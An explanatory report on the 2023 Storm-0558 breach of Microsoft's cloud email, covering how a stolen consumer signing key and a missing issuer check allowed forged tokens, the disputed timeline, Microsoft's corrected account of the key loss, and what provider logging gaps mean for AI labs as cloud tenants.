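# The Storm-0558 breach of Microsoft's cloud: what customers can see when their provider fails, and what that means for AI labs

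## Cloud tenants, signing keys and the 2023 intrusion in outline

The Storm-0558 breach was an espionage operation in May and June 2023 in which a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government read email in Microsoft's cloud. The group had a copy of a secret key that Microsoft used to vouch for its users' identities, which let the group pose as the owner of almost any mailbox that Microsoft hosted. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion when the US Department of State, one of its customers, saw odd activity in its own mail records on 15 June and contacted the company the next day. State's spokesman, Matthew Miller, later called the breach "a hack of Microsoft systems that the State Department uncovered", according to ABC 17 News' *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from senior State Department officials in May*.

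The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, formed in 2022, was a panel of federal officials and private-sector specialists that examined major cyber incidents for the US government. It interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

### Providers, tenants and the division of security work

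A cloud provider runs computing, storage or software services for others on its own machines. A tenant is a customer whose data and accounts are kept in a separate partition of those shared systems. The State Department and the other victims were tenants of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, and they all relied on the same system to control who could open a mailbox.

Cloud providers split security work with their tenants under a model they call "shared responsibility", and the split depends on what the tenant rents. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a tenant that builds its own application on a provider's platform leaves the operating system to the provider but still answers for its code and configuration. A tenant that rents finished software, such as hosted email, leaves the whole technical stack to the provider but remains responsible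 for its data, its settings and deciding who may use the service. Under every arrangement, Microsoft holds the tenant responsible for data, endpoints (laptops, phones and the like), accounts and access management.

In access management, this division is weaker than it looks. The tenant decides who may log in, but the provider's systems enforce that decision. A department can require long passwords and a second login factor for every employee and still depend on those systems to detect an impostor. If they accept a false identity, the intruder can get the department's mail even though the department did its part.

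### Tokens and signing keys

When an employee signs in to hosted email, the provider's identity system checks the password and any second factor, then issues an authentication token, which is a signed digital statement of who the user is. The employee's browser sends the mail service this token instead of the password. The mail service checks the token's signature and opens the mailbox if it is valid.

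The signature depends on a pair of mathematically related keys. The identity system keeps one, the signing key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a token with text *m*, it computes a signature *s* = Sign(secret key, *m*). Any service can then run a test, Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the secret key produced *s* from exactly that text, so the test fails if even one character of the token has been changed.

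The test establishes that somebody with the secret key signed the text, but not who it was. A thief with a copy of the key can write any user's name into a token and sign it on their own machine, and the mail service will accept it. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) calls this token forgery. The identity system is not involved, so there is no password prompt, no second factor, and no entry in its record of issued tokens.

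Microsoft ran two identity systems with separate keys. One served consumers with a Microsoft account (MSA). The other served organisations and was called Azure Active Directory in 2023; it is now Entra ID. The stolen key was a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016. It should have worked only for consumer services such as Outlook.com, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens meant it also gave access to organisations' mailboxes.

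### Two kinds of log

Whether a tenant can detect a failure of this sort depends on which logs it receives. A data-access log, which is available to the tenant, records who or what read the tenant's data. For Exchange Online, the relevant record is MailItemsAccessed, which in 2023 came only with a premium licence. A provider-internal log, which tenants do not receive, covers the provider's own systems, such as which tokens the identity system issued or who opened the signing-key store.

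In the data-access log, the use of a forged token looks like an authorized user reading mail, and it stands out only against a baseline, a record of normal activity. The State Department had built one. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, explains that the affected agency had combined MailItemsAccessed records with a baseline of normal Outlook use, including which applications usually opened mailboxes.

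In the provider's internal logs, the same token appears as a mismatch, because the mail service has accepted a credential that the identity system has no record of issuing. Microsoft's analysts found this mismatch, but they were looking only because State had called. Their first theory was that malware on State's devices was stealing genuine tokens, and they needed several more days of analysis to discard it. State could tell that something was reading its mail but had no way to find out how. Microsoft had no alarm on the records that would have explained it.

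### Chronology

The dates below come mainly from the Board's report. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) contains both the September 2023 explanation and its later correction on the same page.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft creates the consumer signing key. |
| March 2021 | The planned retirement date for the key passes; Microsoft leaves it valid. |
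| April–August 2021 | Storm-0558 has access to Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account. |
| 15 May 2023 | Earliest date Microsoft has given for the group's access to mailboxes. |
| 15 June 2023 | State's security operations centre detects anomalies in access to its mail. |
| 16 June 2023 | An alert rule of State's own design fires several times; State contacts Microsoft. |
| 19 June 2023 | State confirms the intrusion; Microsoft notifies a first British victim. |
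| 23 June 2023 | Microsoft tells the US Department of Commerce that it is a victim too. |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key. |
| 26–27 June 2023 | Microsoft establishes that the group has been forging tokens and gives the incident its highest urgency rating. |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft discloses the intrusion publicly. |
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft explains the loss of the key: a crashed program's memory file, it says, carried the key out of a secure environment. |
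| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects the explanation: it has found no such file containing the key. |
| 2 April 2024 | The Board's report, dated 20 March, becomes public. |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun before 15 May, because Microsoft based its start date on logs that it normally kept for only 30 days. Microsoft's list of the proxy servers that the group used in the campaign starts on 9 March, but a running server does not prove that anyone was reading mail through it. The Board also says the key was invalidated on 24 June and the forgery discovered on 26 June, but does not explain why the key was invalidated first.

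Microsoft believes that the 2021 intrusion led to the one in 2023, mainly because it knows of no other time this group entered its network. It told the Board that it had no direct evidence of a link.

### Who Storm-0558 is

Microsoft uses "Storm" followed by four digits as a temporary label for a cluster of hacking activity it has not yet fully identified. In August 2024 it gave Storm-0558 a permanent name, Antique Typhoon. "Typhoon" is Microsoft's family name for Chinese state actors. Most of the literature still uses the old label.

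In July 2023 Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was based in China and high confidence that it was distinct from other Chinese hacking teams. Part of the evidence was that its core hours matched a working day of eight to five, Monday to Friday, in China. It had usually targeted American and European diplomatic, economic and legislative bodies, along with people connected to Taiwan or the Uyghurs. The Board traced the group's activity back to about 2000.

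The Board's summary also ties Storm-0558 to two well-known operations. Operation Aurora struck Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009. In 2011, intruders at the security firm RSA stole the secrets behind SecurID, a login-code system that tens of millions of people relied on. The body of the report supports a narrower claim, that Google's Threat Analysis Group linked the group behind both operations to "at least one entity" with ties to Storm-0558. That link could reflect shared people, shared tools or a single continuous organisation.

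Still, the methods were closely similar. The Aurora intruders wanted to know where Google kept the source code for its login system, which engineers worked on it, and how companies managed the keys behind login cookies. At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, concluded that every technology provider had therefore been on notice for more than a decade. His remarks are in the committee's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025).

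Officials disagreed about how skilled the operation was. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, called it unsophisticated "by any measure", while the FBI and CISA told the Board that the group was highly sophisticated, particularly in its knowledge of identity systems. They may have been judging different things. Green was referring to the weaknesses that the group exploited, which he thought basic precautions would have removed. The group still had to understand Microsoft's token system well enough to find a flaw that Microsoft had missed.

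### Who was hit

The final count of victims is 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The organisations included the State and Commerce Departments, the House of Representatives and three think tanks. Outside the United States, they included four government entities, three private companies and four educational bodies. The personal accounts were consumer accounts, some of them Hotmail addresses, and most of their owners had some connection to the targeted organisations. At least 391 of these accounts were in the United States. The individual victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and R. Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing.

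The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Reuters' *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from US State Department in Microsoft hack* (2023), citing a Senate staffer who attended a briefing, reported that the emails came from ten accounts, all but one belonging to people who worked on East Asia and the Pacific. The State Department mailboxes in the Board's narrative add up to 13, perhaps because the group opened some without copying much from them. Several belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June. The Senate staffer said the group also obtained a list of every email address in the department. No comparable total exists for the other victims, and the number of emails stolen in Britain is unknown.

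The key and the validation flaw together gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, so these numbers reflect the group's choice of targets. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to lower its chances of detection.

Microsoft's first public figure was higher than 22. Microsoft (2023) announced on 11 July that the intrusion had affected "approximately 25 organizations", and a companion statement, *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, added "a small number" of related consumer accounts. Neither Microsoft nor the Board has publicly explained the difference between 25 and 22. The most likely explanation is that 25 was a round number from an unfinished inquiry. Microsoft was identifying victims in stages. It first reported three affected accounts to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and later found more. In November 2023 it told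 the Board that the number of affected customers had not changed, which fits a rounded figure better than a later finding that three organisations were unaffected. Rounding does not explain the difference between "a small number" of consumer accounts and the later figure of 503.

### AI labs as tenants

Many AI labs are also cloud tenants. Their most valuable asset is usually their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A lab that trains or runs its models on rented machines relies on identity systems and key stores that it cannot inspect to protect those weights. For its own AI services, Microsoft treats securing the infrastructure and model hosting as the provider's responsibility, as it does with hosted email.

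The State Department had a log, MailItemsAccessed, that recorded each time its mail was read, and analysts who knew what normal access looked like. A lab may have neither for its weights. The Board found that providers do not offer comparable logs for every type of critical business data. An intruder who used a provider's own secrets to reach a lab's weights might leave no trace in the records the lab receives, or might leave one that nobody there recognises.

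## How a stolen consumer key opened government mailboxes

Exchange Online accepted government employees' tokens signed with a consumer key because its code did not check whether that key could sign tokens for their accounts. Microsoft had also left the key valid for more than two years after its planned retirement. With the check in place, Storm-0558 could have used forged tokens to enter only consumer mailboxes, and if Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the group could not have used it at all.

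### The two checks on a token

An authentication token has a header, a body and a signature. The header identifies the key used to sign the token. The body contains the token's issuer, user, intended service and expiry time. The signature covers both the header and the body.

A service that receives a token looks up the token's key identifier in the identity system's published list of public keys, then uses the matching key to check the signature. The service must also check that the key is allowed to sign for the issuer named in the token, because a consumer key can produce a valid signature on a token that names a government department.

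For a token with text *m*, signature *s* and key identifier *k*, a service that trusts keys from more than one issuer should therefore require two things:

1. Verify(public key *k*, *m*, *s*) succeeds.
2. Key *k* belongs to the issuer named in *m*.

The first check uses cryptography, while the second only compares two names. Developers can easily leave out the second check because genuine tokens pass without it, so users notice nothing and tests that use only genuine tokens still succeed.

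*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020), published by the internet standards body IETF, requires applications to reject a token if the key that signed it does not belong to the issuer the token names. Jones worked at Microsoft, and the rule had already been published when Exchange Online broke it.

### A worked example

Suppose that an imaginary Harbour Ministry keeps its mail with a cloud provider, and that the provider publishes this list of public keys:

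| Key identifier | Public key | Signs for |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | *n* = 55, *e* = 3 | Consumer accounts |
| 87 | *n* = 91, *e* = 5 | Organisations |

These are miniature keys for RSA, the signature method that Microsoft's identity platform uses. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the secret number from the public ones. A thief has the secret number for key 41, which is 27.

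The thief writes a header that names key 41. The body gives the issuer as the Harbour Ministry, the user as Ana Ruiz, the service as mail and the expiry time as six that evening. A public formula called a hash function then reduces the whole text to a number, in this case 8. To sign, the thief raises 8 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder:

8²⁷ mod 55 = 2

The thief attaches the signature, 2, and sends the token to the mail service. The service finds key 41 on the list and undoes the signature with the public numbers:

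2³ mod 55 = 8

It also runs the hash function on the text it received and gets 8. The two results match, so the first check passes. If someone had changed the user's name after the signing, the hash would have been a different number, say 13, and the check would have failed. The service then checks that the token is for mail and has not expired. Those checks pass too, because the thief chose the values.

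The last check compares the last column of the list with the issuer in the token. Key 41 signs for consumer accounts, but the token names the Harbour Ministry, so a service that makes this comparison rejects the token. Exchange Online did not make this comparison, and a service built the same way would open Ana Ruiz's mailbox. The thief could then put another name in the token's body and repeat the calculation for any user of any organisation on the service.

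### How the second check went missing

Microsoft publishes separate lists of trusted keys for applications that serve consumers, organisations or both, according to *Compromised Microsoft Key*, a July 2023 analysis by the cloud security company Wiz. If a service uses a list that contains only organisations' keys, it won't find a consumer key there, so it will reject a token forged with one even without the second check.

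In September 2018 Microsoft introduced a common list of consumer and organisational keys because customers wanted to build applications that served both groups. A key's presence on this list no longer showed whose tokens it could sign. Microsoft labelled each key with its issuer, and its documentation told developers to compare that label with the issuer in the token. According to Wiz, this labelling was Microsoft's own extension to the sign-in standard, and each application's owner was responsible for using it.

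The comparison also takes slightly more work than with an ordinary identity system, which has one fixed issuer name. In a copy of the common settings held by KIT, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the issuer is a template with a blank for the tenant's identifier. A developer has to fill in the blank before making the comparison.

Microsoft did not add the new comparison to the code libraries it supplied for checking tokens. The libraries tested the signature but left developers to check the issuer. In 2022 Microsoft's mail system moved to the common list. The mail system's developers "incorrectly assumed libraries performed complete validation", as Microsoft explained in September 2023, and did not write the issuer check themselves. By then the documentation had described that check for about four years.

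The Cyber Safety Review Board gives the same account but puts more emphasis on the libraries, which Microsoft's partners also used. That emphasis seems right, because Microsoft's own developers misunderstood what the libraries did even though the company wrote the list, the documentation and the libraries, and ran the mail system. Outside developers had less chance of understanding the libraries correctly.

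Microsoft's leading theory is that the group took the key in 2021. If so, the group probably held it for months before Microsoft accidentally made it work on organisations' mail in 2022. Microsoft does not know when the group found this flaw. It told the Board that the group may have found it by trial and error, and that the group had been researching Microsoft's technology and getting round its security measures in test tenants.

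### Exchanging one token for another

A second flaw helped the group keep its access. Outlook Web Access (OWA), the browser version of Microsoft's mail program, has a function that exchanges a user's sign-in token for an access token, which opens the mail store. According to Microsoft's (2023) analysis of 14 July, the group presented a forged token through the normal sign-in route, obtained an access token from this function and used it to retrieve messages.

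The function should have accepted only tokens from one of Microsoft's two identity systems. It also accepted access tokens that it had issued earlier, and gave out new ones in return. The group could therefore renew its access like this:

forged token → access token 1 → access token 2 → access token 3 …

Expiry normally limits the damage from a stolen token, but not if the holder can keep exchanging old tokens for new ones. The group's scripts included a routine for this.

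The group held the signing key and could forge a new token whenever it liked, so it didn't need renewals. The exchange mattered more for the clean-up, because it gave the group access tokens issued by Microsoft's own mail service. To shut the group out, Microsoft had to deal with these tokens as well as the key. Wiz raised the same concern about customers' applications, where an intruder could have used a forged token to create other credentials or a back door that would still work after the key no longer did.

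The token exchange also hid the forgery from Microsoft's investigators at first, because they initially saw the mail service's own access tokens. Once they knew that no issued token had been used to obtain them, they suspected that the group had stolen one of the organisations' signing keys. Further analysis then showed that the signatures came from a consumer key.

### Why a 2016 key still worked in 2023

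Identity systems limit the harm from stolen signing keys by replacing keys regularly, a practice called rotation. Microsoft had automated rotation for organisations, but its consumer system, designed more than 20 years ago, still relied on staff to rotate keys by hand, which they did infrequently. Microsoft intended to automate this too but had not done so before the intrusion.

In 2021 Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual rotation process. The 2016 key had been due to retire that March, but Microsoft told the Board that unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems had delayed its removal. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys, so nothing prompted them to resume rotation.

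Stopping key rotation may have looked safe. If an operator withdraws a key too early, services reject genuine tokens and lock users out, and people notice immediately. An old key left in place causes no visible trouble unless someone steals it. Microsoft's guidance to outside developers calls applications that need manual key updates "inherently less secure and less reliable", but its own consumer system had a similar weakness in the part that issued tokens.

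Microsoft has described the stolen key as "inactive", although services accepted its signatures. Retiring a key takes two steps. The identity system first stops signing tokens with it. Once the last genuine tokens have expired, the operator removes the key's public half from the trusted list. Microsoft had apparently stopped signing with the 2016 key but had not removed it from the list, so services that used the list still accepted signatures made with it.

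Wiz used old copies of the list in the Internet Archive to work out how long this lasted. One key had been on the list since at least 2016 and disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023. The digital fingerprint of its certificate, a file that accompanies the public key, matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The certificate was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, but the mail service still accepted forged tokens in 2023, so its check evidently did not depend on the expiry date.

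The Board rightly concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set an alert for ageing keys. Whether rotation would have kept the group out depends on how it got the key, which nobody has established. If the group had lasting access to the key store, it could have taken the replacement too.

### How far the key could reach

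Microsoft's first statements described an attack on email. Wiz examined the published key lists and Microsoft's documentation and found that many other applications trusted the same key. The risk depended on whom an application served and whether it made the issuer check:

| Users the application accepts | Could a token signed with the stolen key get in? |
|---|---|
| Consumers only | Yes, as any consumer |
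| Consumers and organisations | Yes, as any consumer; also as an organisation's user if the application omitted the issuer check |
| Several organisations, no consumers | Only if the developer had wrongly chosen the common list |
| One organisation | No |

The exposed applications included the consumer sides of SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, as well as other companies' applications with a "Login with Microsoft" button. Wiz thought that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable, but it found that only those using version 2.0 of Microsoft's sign-in protocol trusted the key. According to Microsoft's *access tokens*, version 1.0 is the default for web services that serve only organisations.

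Microsoft said it had seen the group use forged tokens only against OWA and Outlook.com, its consumer mail service. Wiz described what the key could open, so its account is consistent with Microsoft's. Wiz had no copy of the secret key and could not test a forged token on a live service. It thanked Microsoft's team for helping to make its analysis technically accurate.

The Board accepted both points. It reported that Microsoft was confident the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online, and it found that the group could have used the key against other applications, including those of other companies. Some of these applications trusted the key by design because they served consumers, while others trusted it by mistake because their code did not validate tokens properly.

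Microsoft's observations are more reassuring about its own applications than about other companies'. Microsoft had logs for its own services, and a consumer key on an organisation's token was easy to find once its analysts knew to look for it. Other companies' applications check tokens on their own machines, using a public list of keys that they have already downloaded. They do not have to report the results to Microsoft, so Microsoft's logs could not rule out forged sign-ins in those applications.

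Microsoft also tracked the group directly, which might have revealed other targets. The group's history of email espionage makes it likely that mail was the main objective. Still, the evidence that it left other companies' applications alone is weaker than the evidence about Microsoft's own services. Wiz found that most of those companies' applications did not keep the logs needed to tell whether the group had accessed them, and CISA told the Board that Microsoft's public statements did not fully explain what else the key could do.

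### Why a tenant finds no issuance record

A forger signs tokens offline, so creating one leaves no trace in a tenant's sign-in records. The first event anyone could log is the token's use.

Wiz recommended that tenants running their own applications search the application logs for the stolen key's identifier, which appears in the header of every token signed with it. Microsoft's systems no longer signed with the key, so any match would be suspicious. But most applications do not log the header or the raw token.

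Wiz also suggested searching the logs of applications that accept only organisations' users. These logs more often include the issuer, and tokens from the consumer system should not appear in them. But this search would miss forged tokens that list the victim's organisation as the issuer, like the one in the toy example and those that opened government mailboxes.

Customers of hosted email cannot run either search, because the provider operates the application and checks the token. According to the Board, the logs Microsoft gave customers did not show how the tokens in the intrusion were related. At best, customers could see which messages someone had read and through which application.

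Once Microsoft understood the method, its analysts could search for organisations' tokens signed with a consumer key. None of Microsoft's systems produces that combination, so the search found the group's requests across both consumer and organisational services. Exchange Online should have made the same check when a token arrived. If Microsoft had built that check in earlier and set an alarm on failures, the group's first attempt could have revealed the intrusion.

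### The fixes, and the disputed date

Microsoft closed the routes in stages. The dates up to 3 July come from Microsoft's 14 July analysis, and the last date comes from Wiz.

| Date in 2023 | Fix |
|---|---|
| 26 June | OWA stops exchanging its own earlier access tokens for new ones. |
| 27 June | OWA rejects tokens signed with the stolen key. |
| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key and revokes every consumer signing key valid at the time of the incident. |
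| 3 July | Microsoft blocks the key for all affected consumer customers, so that tokens already issued stop working. |
| 12 July | Microsoft adds the issuer check to its official library for developers. |

Microsoft issued the new consumer keys from updated systems, which it had isolated further from its corporate network, and moved the keys to the store it used for organisations. It also had to clear saved data from other services, since a service with an old copy of the key list might still accept a key that Microsoft had withdrawn. The Board reports that Microsoft had corrected the validation flaw in its own applications by 3 July. The work was harder because those applications used different libraries to check tokens.

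Other companies had to install the new library themselves. Microsoft told them they faced no immediate risk, because the stolen key no longer worked, and suggested updating at their next maintenance window. That advice was reasonable for the stolen key, but an application that still lacked the issuer check would remain open to anyone who stole another consumer key on the common list. Microsoft's guidance now recommends that applications fetch keys separately for each tenant, even when they serve several.

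The Board and Microsoft disagree about when the stolen key stopped working. The Board says Microsoft invalidated it on 24 June, two days before the company understood that the group was forging tokens. The Board cites two sources for this, including Microsoft's 14 July analysis, but the fixes listed in that analysis begin on 26 June, and the first action against the key itself is dated 27 June. The joint advisory from CISA and the FBI gives no dates, but it also says Microsoft blocked the tokens before replacing the key.

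Other evidence supports Microsoft's dates. Wiz found the key still on the 27 June copy of the public list. Microsoft may have blocked the key inside the mail service earlier, but it had not fully withdrawn it by 24 June. Elsewhere in its report, the Board says that Microsoft had identified the technique by 27 June and then rapidly invalidated the credentials derived from the key. For both dates, the Board describes the same reaction, in which the group turned almost immediately to phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal logins.

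The group's servers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On 28 and 29 June, Microsoft first saw four new servers for presenting tokens, and the last of these went offline on 4 July, about a day after the final block. The group may have used them to reach consumer accounts that were still open to it until 3 July, or only to test whether its tokens still worked.

Microsoft most likely discovered the forgery on 26 June, blocked the key for organisations' mail on 27 June and finished blocking it for consumer accounts on 3 July. The Board's date, 24 June, may refer to a narrower step, but neither document describes one. If Microsoft's dates are right, organisations' mailboxes stayed exposed about three days longer than the Board's date implies, and some consumer accounts up to nine days longer.

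## How the key was lost, and what Microsoft could not establish

Microsoft disabled the stolen key within days of discovering the forgery, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, the company still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained it. In September 2023 Microsoft had published an explanation that traced the theft back to a crashed program. It soon realised that it had no evidence for the central step in that explanation, but did not correct it for six months.

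### The 2021 intrusion

Microsoft's explanation depends on an earlier break-in. In April 2020 the company completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G and advanced networking. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already targeted an Affirmed engineer for their experience in those fields and compromised the engineer's device. If so, the group was probably seeking telecoms technology at first, and the purchase gave it a way into Microsoft.

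After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which also worked from the compromised device. The group captured an authentication token and used it to pose as the engineer on Microsoft's corporate network. This technique, called token replay, requires no signing key because the identity system has already issued the token. A Microsoft spokesperson said token-stealing malware had compromised the account, according to TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*.

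The group had this access from April to August 2021. It opened various documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and Microsoft concluded that the group was looking for information about identity systems and the management of Azure, the company's cloud platform. Microsoft also believes that the group obtained sensitive authentication and identity data. This shows that the group was interested in a relevant subject at a plausible time, but not that it found a key.

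Microsoft told the Board that it checks some acquired companies for existing intrusions, depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, and that its auditors may examine them again afterwards. Any checks it made on Affirmed Networks missed the compromised device. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged at the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing in June 2024 that this was inadequate, and said the company was adding a deputy chief information security officer who would work only on integrating acquired companies.

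### The explanation of September 2023

An engineer's corporate account should not have given access to a signing key, because Microsoft signs tokens in an isolated production network. Staff there need dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware login devices, and cannot use email or browse the web. The corporate network allows email and web browsing, which makes its users easier to attack. Microsoft's policy was that keys should never leave the production network, so the company had to explain how this one had reached the corporate network.

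Microsoft published its explanation on 6 September 2023. It said the key had been saved in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory made when the program fails so that engineers can find the fault. If a program holds a signing key in memory when it crashes, the dump can contain the key. Microsoft's dumps were supposed to leave out such secrets. The company blamed the failure on a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

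The table sets out each step of the explanation and the evidence for it, as it stood when the Board finished its review.

| Step | Microsoft's account in September 2023 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a dump. | Microsoft presented this as a finding and has not withdrawn it, but the post includes no supporting records. |
| Key enters the dump | A race condition allowed the key to be in the dump. | None. Microsoft has found no dump containing the key, and it later said the race condition had a different effect. |
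| First missed check | Microsoft's systems did not notice the key in the dump. | None, since nobody has shown that the key was there. |
| Move to the corporate network | The dump went to a debugging environment, where engineers study faults. | Microsoft's rules at the time did not forbid such a move. |
| Second missed check | Scans for stray credentials did not find the key. | None for this key, though Microsoft later found limitations in its scanning tools. |
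| Engineer's account | Storm-0558 compromised an account with access to the debugging environment. | Microsoft investigated the 2021 intrusion and knows some of what the group opened. |
| Theft | The group took the key from the dump. | No logs. Microsoft called this the "most probable mechanism". |

The compromise of the engineer's account is the best-supported step. Readers of the original post could not have known that, because Microsoft described almost every step as fact. It wrote that its investigation "found" the crash and the movement of the dump, and it stated without qualification that the dump had contained the key. It admitted to missing evidence only for the last step, so readers would naturally conclude that Microsoft had examined the dump and lacked only a record of the theft.

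The post also gave the impression that Microsoft had closed the route. It described the race condition and the two missed checks, and said after each that Microsoft had corrected the issue. The spokesperson told TechTarget that "issue" covered things such as misconfiguration, operator errors and unintended side effects, and that Microsoft would have written "vulnerability" if that were appropriate.

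### The correction of March 2024

On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction above the original text, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also said the race condition had affected only whether a dump could leave the secure signing environment, not whether the key could be in one. Microsoft had originally called the move to the corporate network consistent with its standard debugging process. It now said it had meant only that such a move could have happened, because the process did not prohibit it at the time. Microsoft has since banned such moves.

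In September, Microsoft blamed the race condition for the key's presence in a crash dump that should have contained no secrets. In the corrected version, the race condition instead helps to explain how a dump could have got out, so the theory no longer explains how the key got into the dump. Microsoft did not revise the list of fixes at the bottom of the page, which still includes resolving a race condition that "allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps".

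Microsoft's "leading hypothesis" remained that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment, and that the group then used the compromised engineer's account to reach it in a debugging environment. Microsoft did not mention a crash dump in this broader version of the theory.

That may resolve an apparent contradiction with the Board's report, which said Microsoft had come to regard the crash-dump theory as no more probable than others. Microsoft could think the key was most likely stolen from the debugging environment without favouring any explanation of how it got there. But the Board took the correction as a sign that Microsoft still considered the crash dump a likely cause. The Board also reported that Microsoft had only theorised that such a leak was technically feasible "in the 2016 timeframe". The Board did not explain how that fits with a crash in 2021.

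Even the broader hypothesis has little direct support. The Board found that Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly. The hypothesis rests mainly on the lack of any other known intrusion by the group and on the compromised account's access to an environment that might have held a stray key.

### Forty-six hypotheses and no record of a theft

Once Microsoft's investigators knew in late June 2023 that someone was forging tokens, they drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had been lost. One was that an insider had stolen it while Microsoft was creating it. Another was that Storm-0558 had a quantum computer powerful enough to break public-key cryptography and had used it to calculate the secret key from the public one.

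Microsoft assigned a team to each hypothesis and gave it three tasks:

1. Prove how the theft occurred.
2. Prove that it could no longer occur in the same way.
3. Prove that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today.

A team could block a possible route and add an alarm without knowing whether the group had used that route. This was a sensible way to work with poor evidence, and it would have protected the replacement keys if the true route was among the 46 hypotheses, but Microsoft could not show that it was. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft told the Board that it was still working on the hypotheses. The Board's report does not say how many Microsoft had ruled out.

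The investigators narrowed the possible explanations somewhat. They found no sign of an intrusion into the identity system and no breach of the signing system's perimeter. An insider-threat inquiry found no evidence of a malicious employee, and Microsoft considered that explanation unlikely. The investigators also obtained the malware that the group used to sign its tokens, which helped them trace its activity in Microsoft's logs. But the malware showed only how the group used the key, which did not indicate how the group had obtained it.

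After re-examining the 2021 intrusion, Microsoft also began searching its whole network for stray copies of the key, since the location of a copy might have shown how the attackers obtained it. The search was still under way when Microsoft briefed the Board, and the company had not reported finding one by the end of the Board's review.

The Board found that Microsoft had no logs or other forensic data that could show how or when the key was stolen. In September 2023 Microsoft blamed its log retention policies for the lack of specific evidence that the group had copied the key out. The group's known access to the corporate network had ended nearly two years before State alerted Microsoft. Enough evidence from 2021 survived for Microsoft to tell that the group had opened SharePoint documents.

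The missing logs would be expected if the group took the key from a debugging environment in 2021 and Microsoft later deleted the records, but they are equally compatible with a theft at another time or from a place where Microsoft kept no adequate records. The group may also have known what its victims were likely to record, since Microsoft's July 2023 analysis described it as keenly aware of its targets' logging policies.

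The Board later advised providers to keep such logs for at least two years after a key expires, which would have covered the whole period in which this key worked.

### Why an unknown cause is worse

If Microsoft had found the key in a crash dump, it could have searched other dumps for keys, worked out who had been able to open those dumps, replaced whatever they exposed and stopped dumps from leaving the signing environment. Because it did not know how the group got the key, Microsoft had to guess which systems needed repair and which other secrets the group might have copied.

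When a key is lost through unknown means, the victim cannot tell how the intruder got in or whether the weakness is still there. The Board therefore considered such a loss "far more significant" than the loss of a key alone. It also found that Microsoft had not resolved whether the group had obtained other keys and sensitive data. CISA had reviewed Microsoft's public statements and found them unclear on whether the group could have reached internal servers or more key material.

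Microsoft replaced its signing keys for consumers and organisations, which made stolen copies of the old keys useless. But this did nothing about other secrets, such as source code or internal passwords, that the group might have taken by the same route.

There is some evidence that the group had no second key ready. After Microsoft invalidated the 2016 key, the group tried and failed to generate new tokens before it turned to phishing. An intruder with another working key, or continuing access to the key store, would have had little reason to turn to phishing. This is reassuring about those mailboxes in the summer of 2023, but less so about secrets the group might have been saving for another purpose.

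At the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing, Representative Dale Strong asked about the danger of having intruders in Microsoft's systems for so long. Smith said he thought the group had kept the key "in storage" after 2021 because it knew that using the key would probably lead to its discovery. He offered no evidence for this, though it is a reasonable guess about an espionage group. If the group did hold the key for two years, it could have held other secrets too.

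The missing date also matters because a theft in 2021 would have left consumer mailboxes open to the group for about two years before anyone noticed, much longer than a theft in 2023. The 30-day logs behind Microsoft's published start date are not enough to establish which year is correct.

### Six months to correct the record

Microsoft told the Board that it realised "soon after publication" that the September post was inaccurate. The correction then took this course:

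| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft publishes the crash-dump explanation and declares its technical investigation concluded. |
| November 2023 | Microsoft tells the Board that it has found no evidence of a dump containing the key. It is considering an update but has made no decision. |
| 5 March 2024 | After several written questions from the Board, Microsoft says it will update the post "in the near future". |
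| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft publishes the correction. |
| 20 March 2024 | The Board completes its report. |

Microsoft gave several reasons for the delay. Early in the review, it told the Board it believed the errors were "not material". When the Board later asked in writing about its plans, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal legally privileged advice. It said it would continue to assess the post, including whether to update it, "upon completion of the investigation". But it published the correction while its investigations were still going on.

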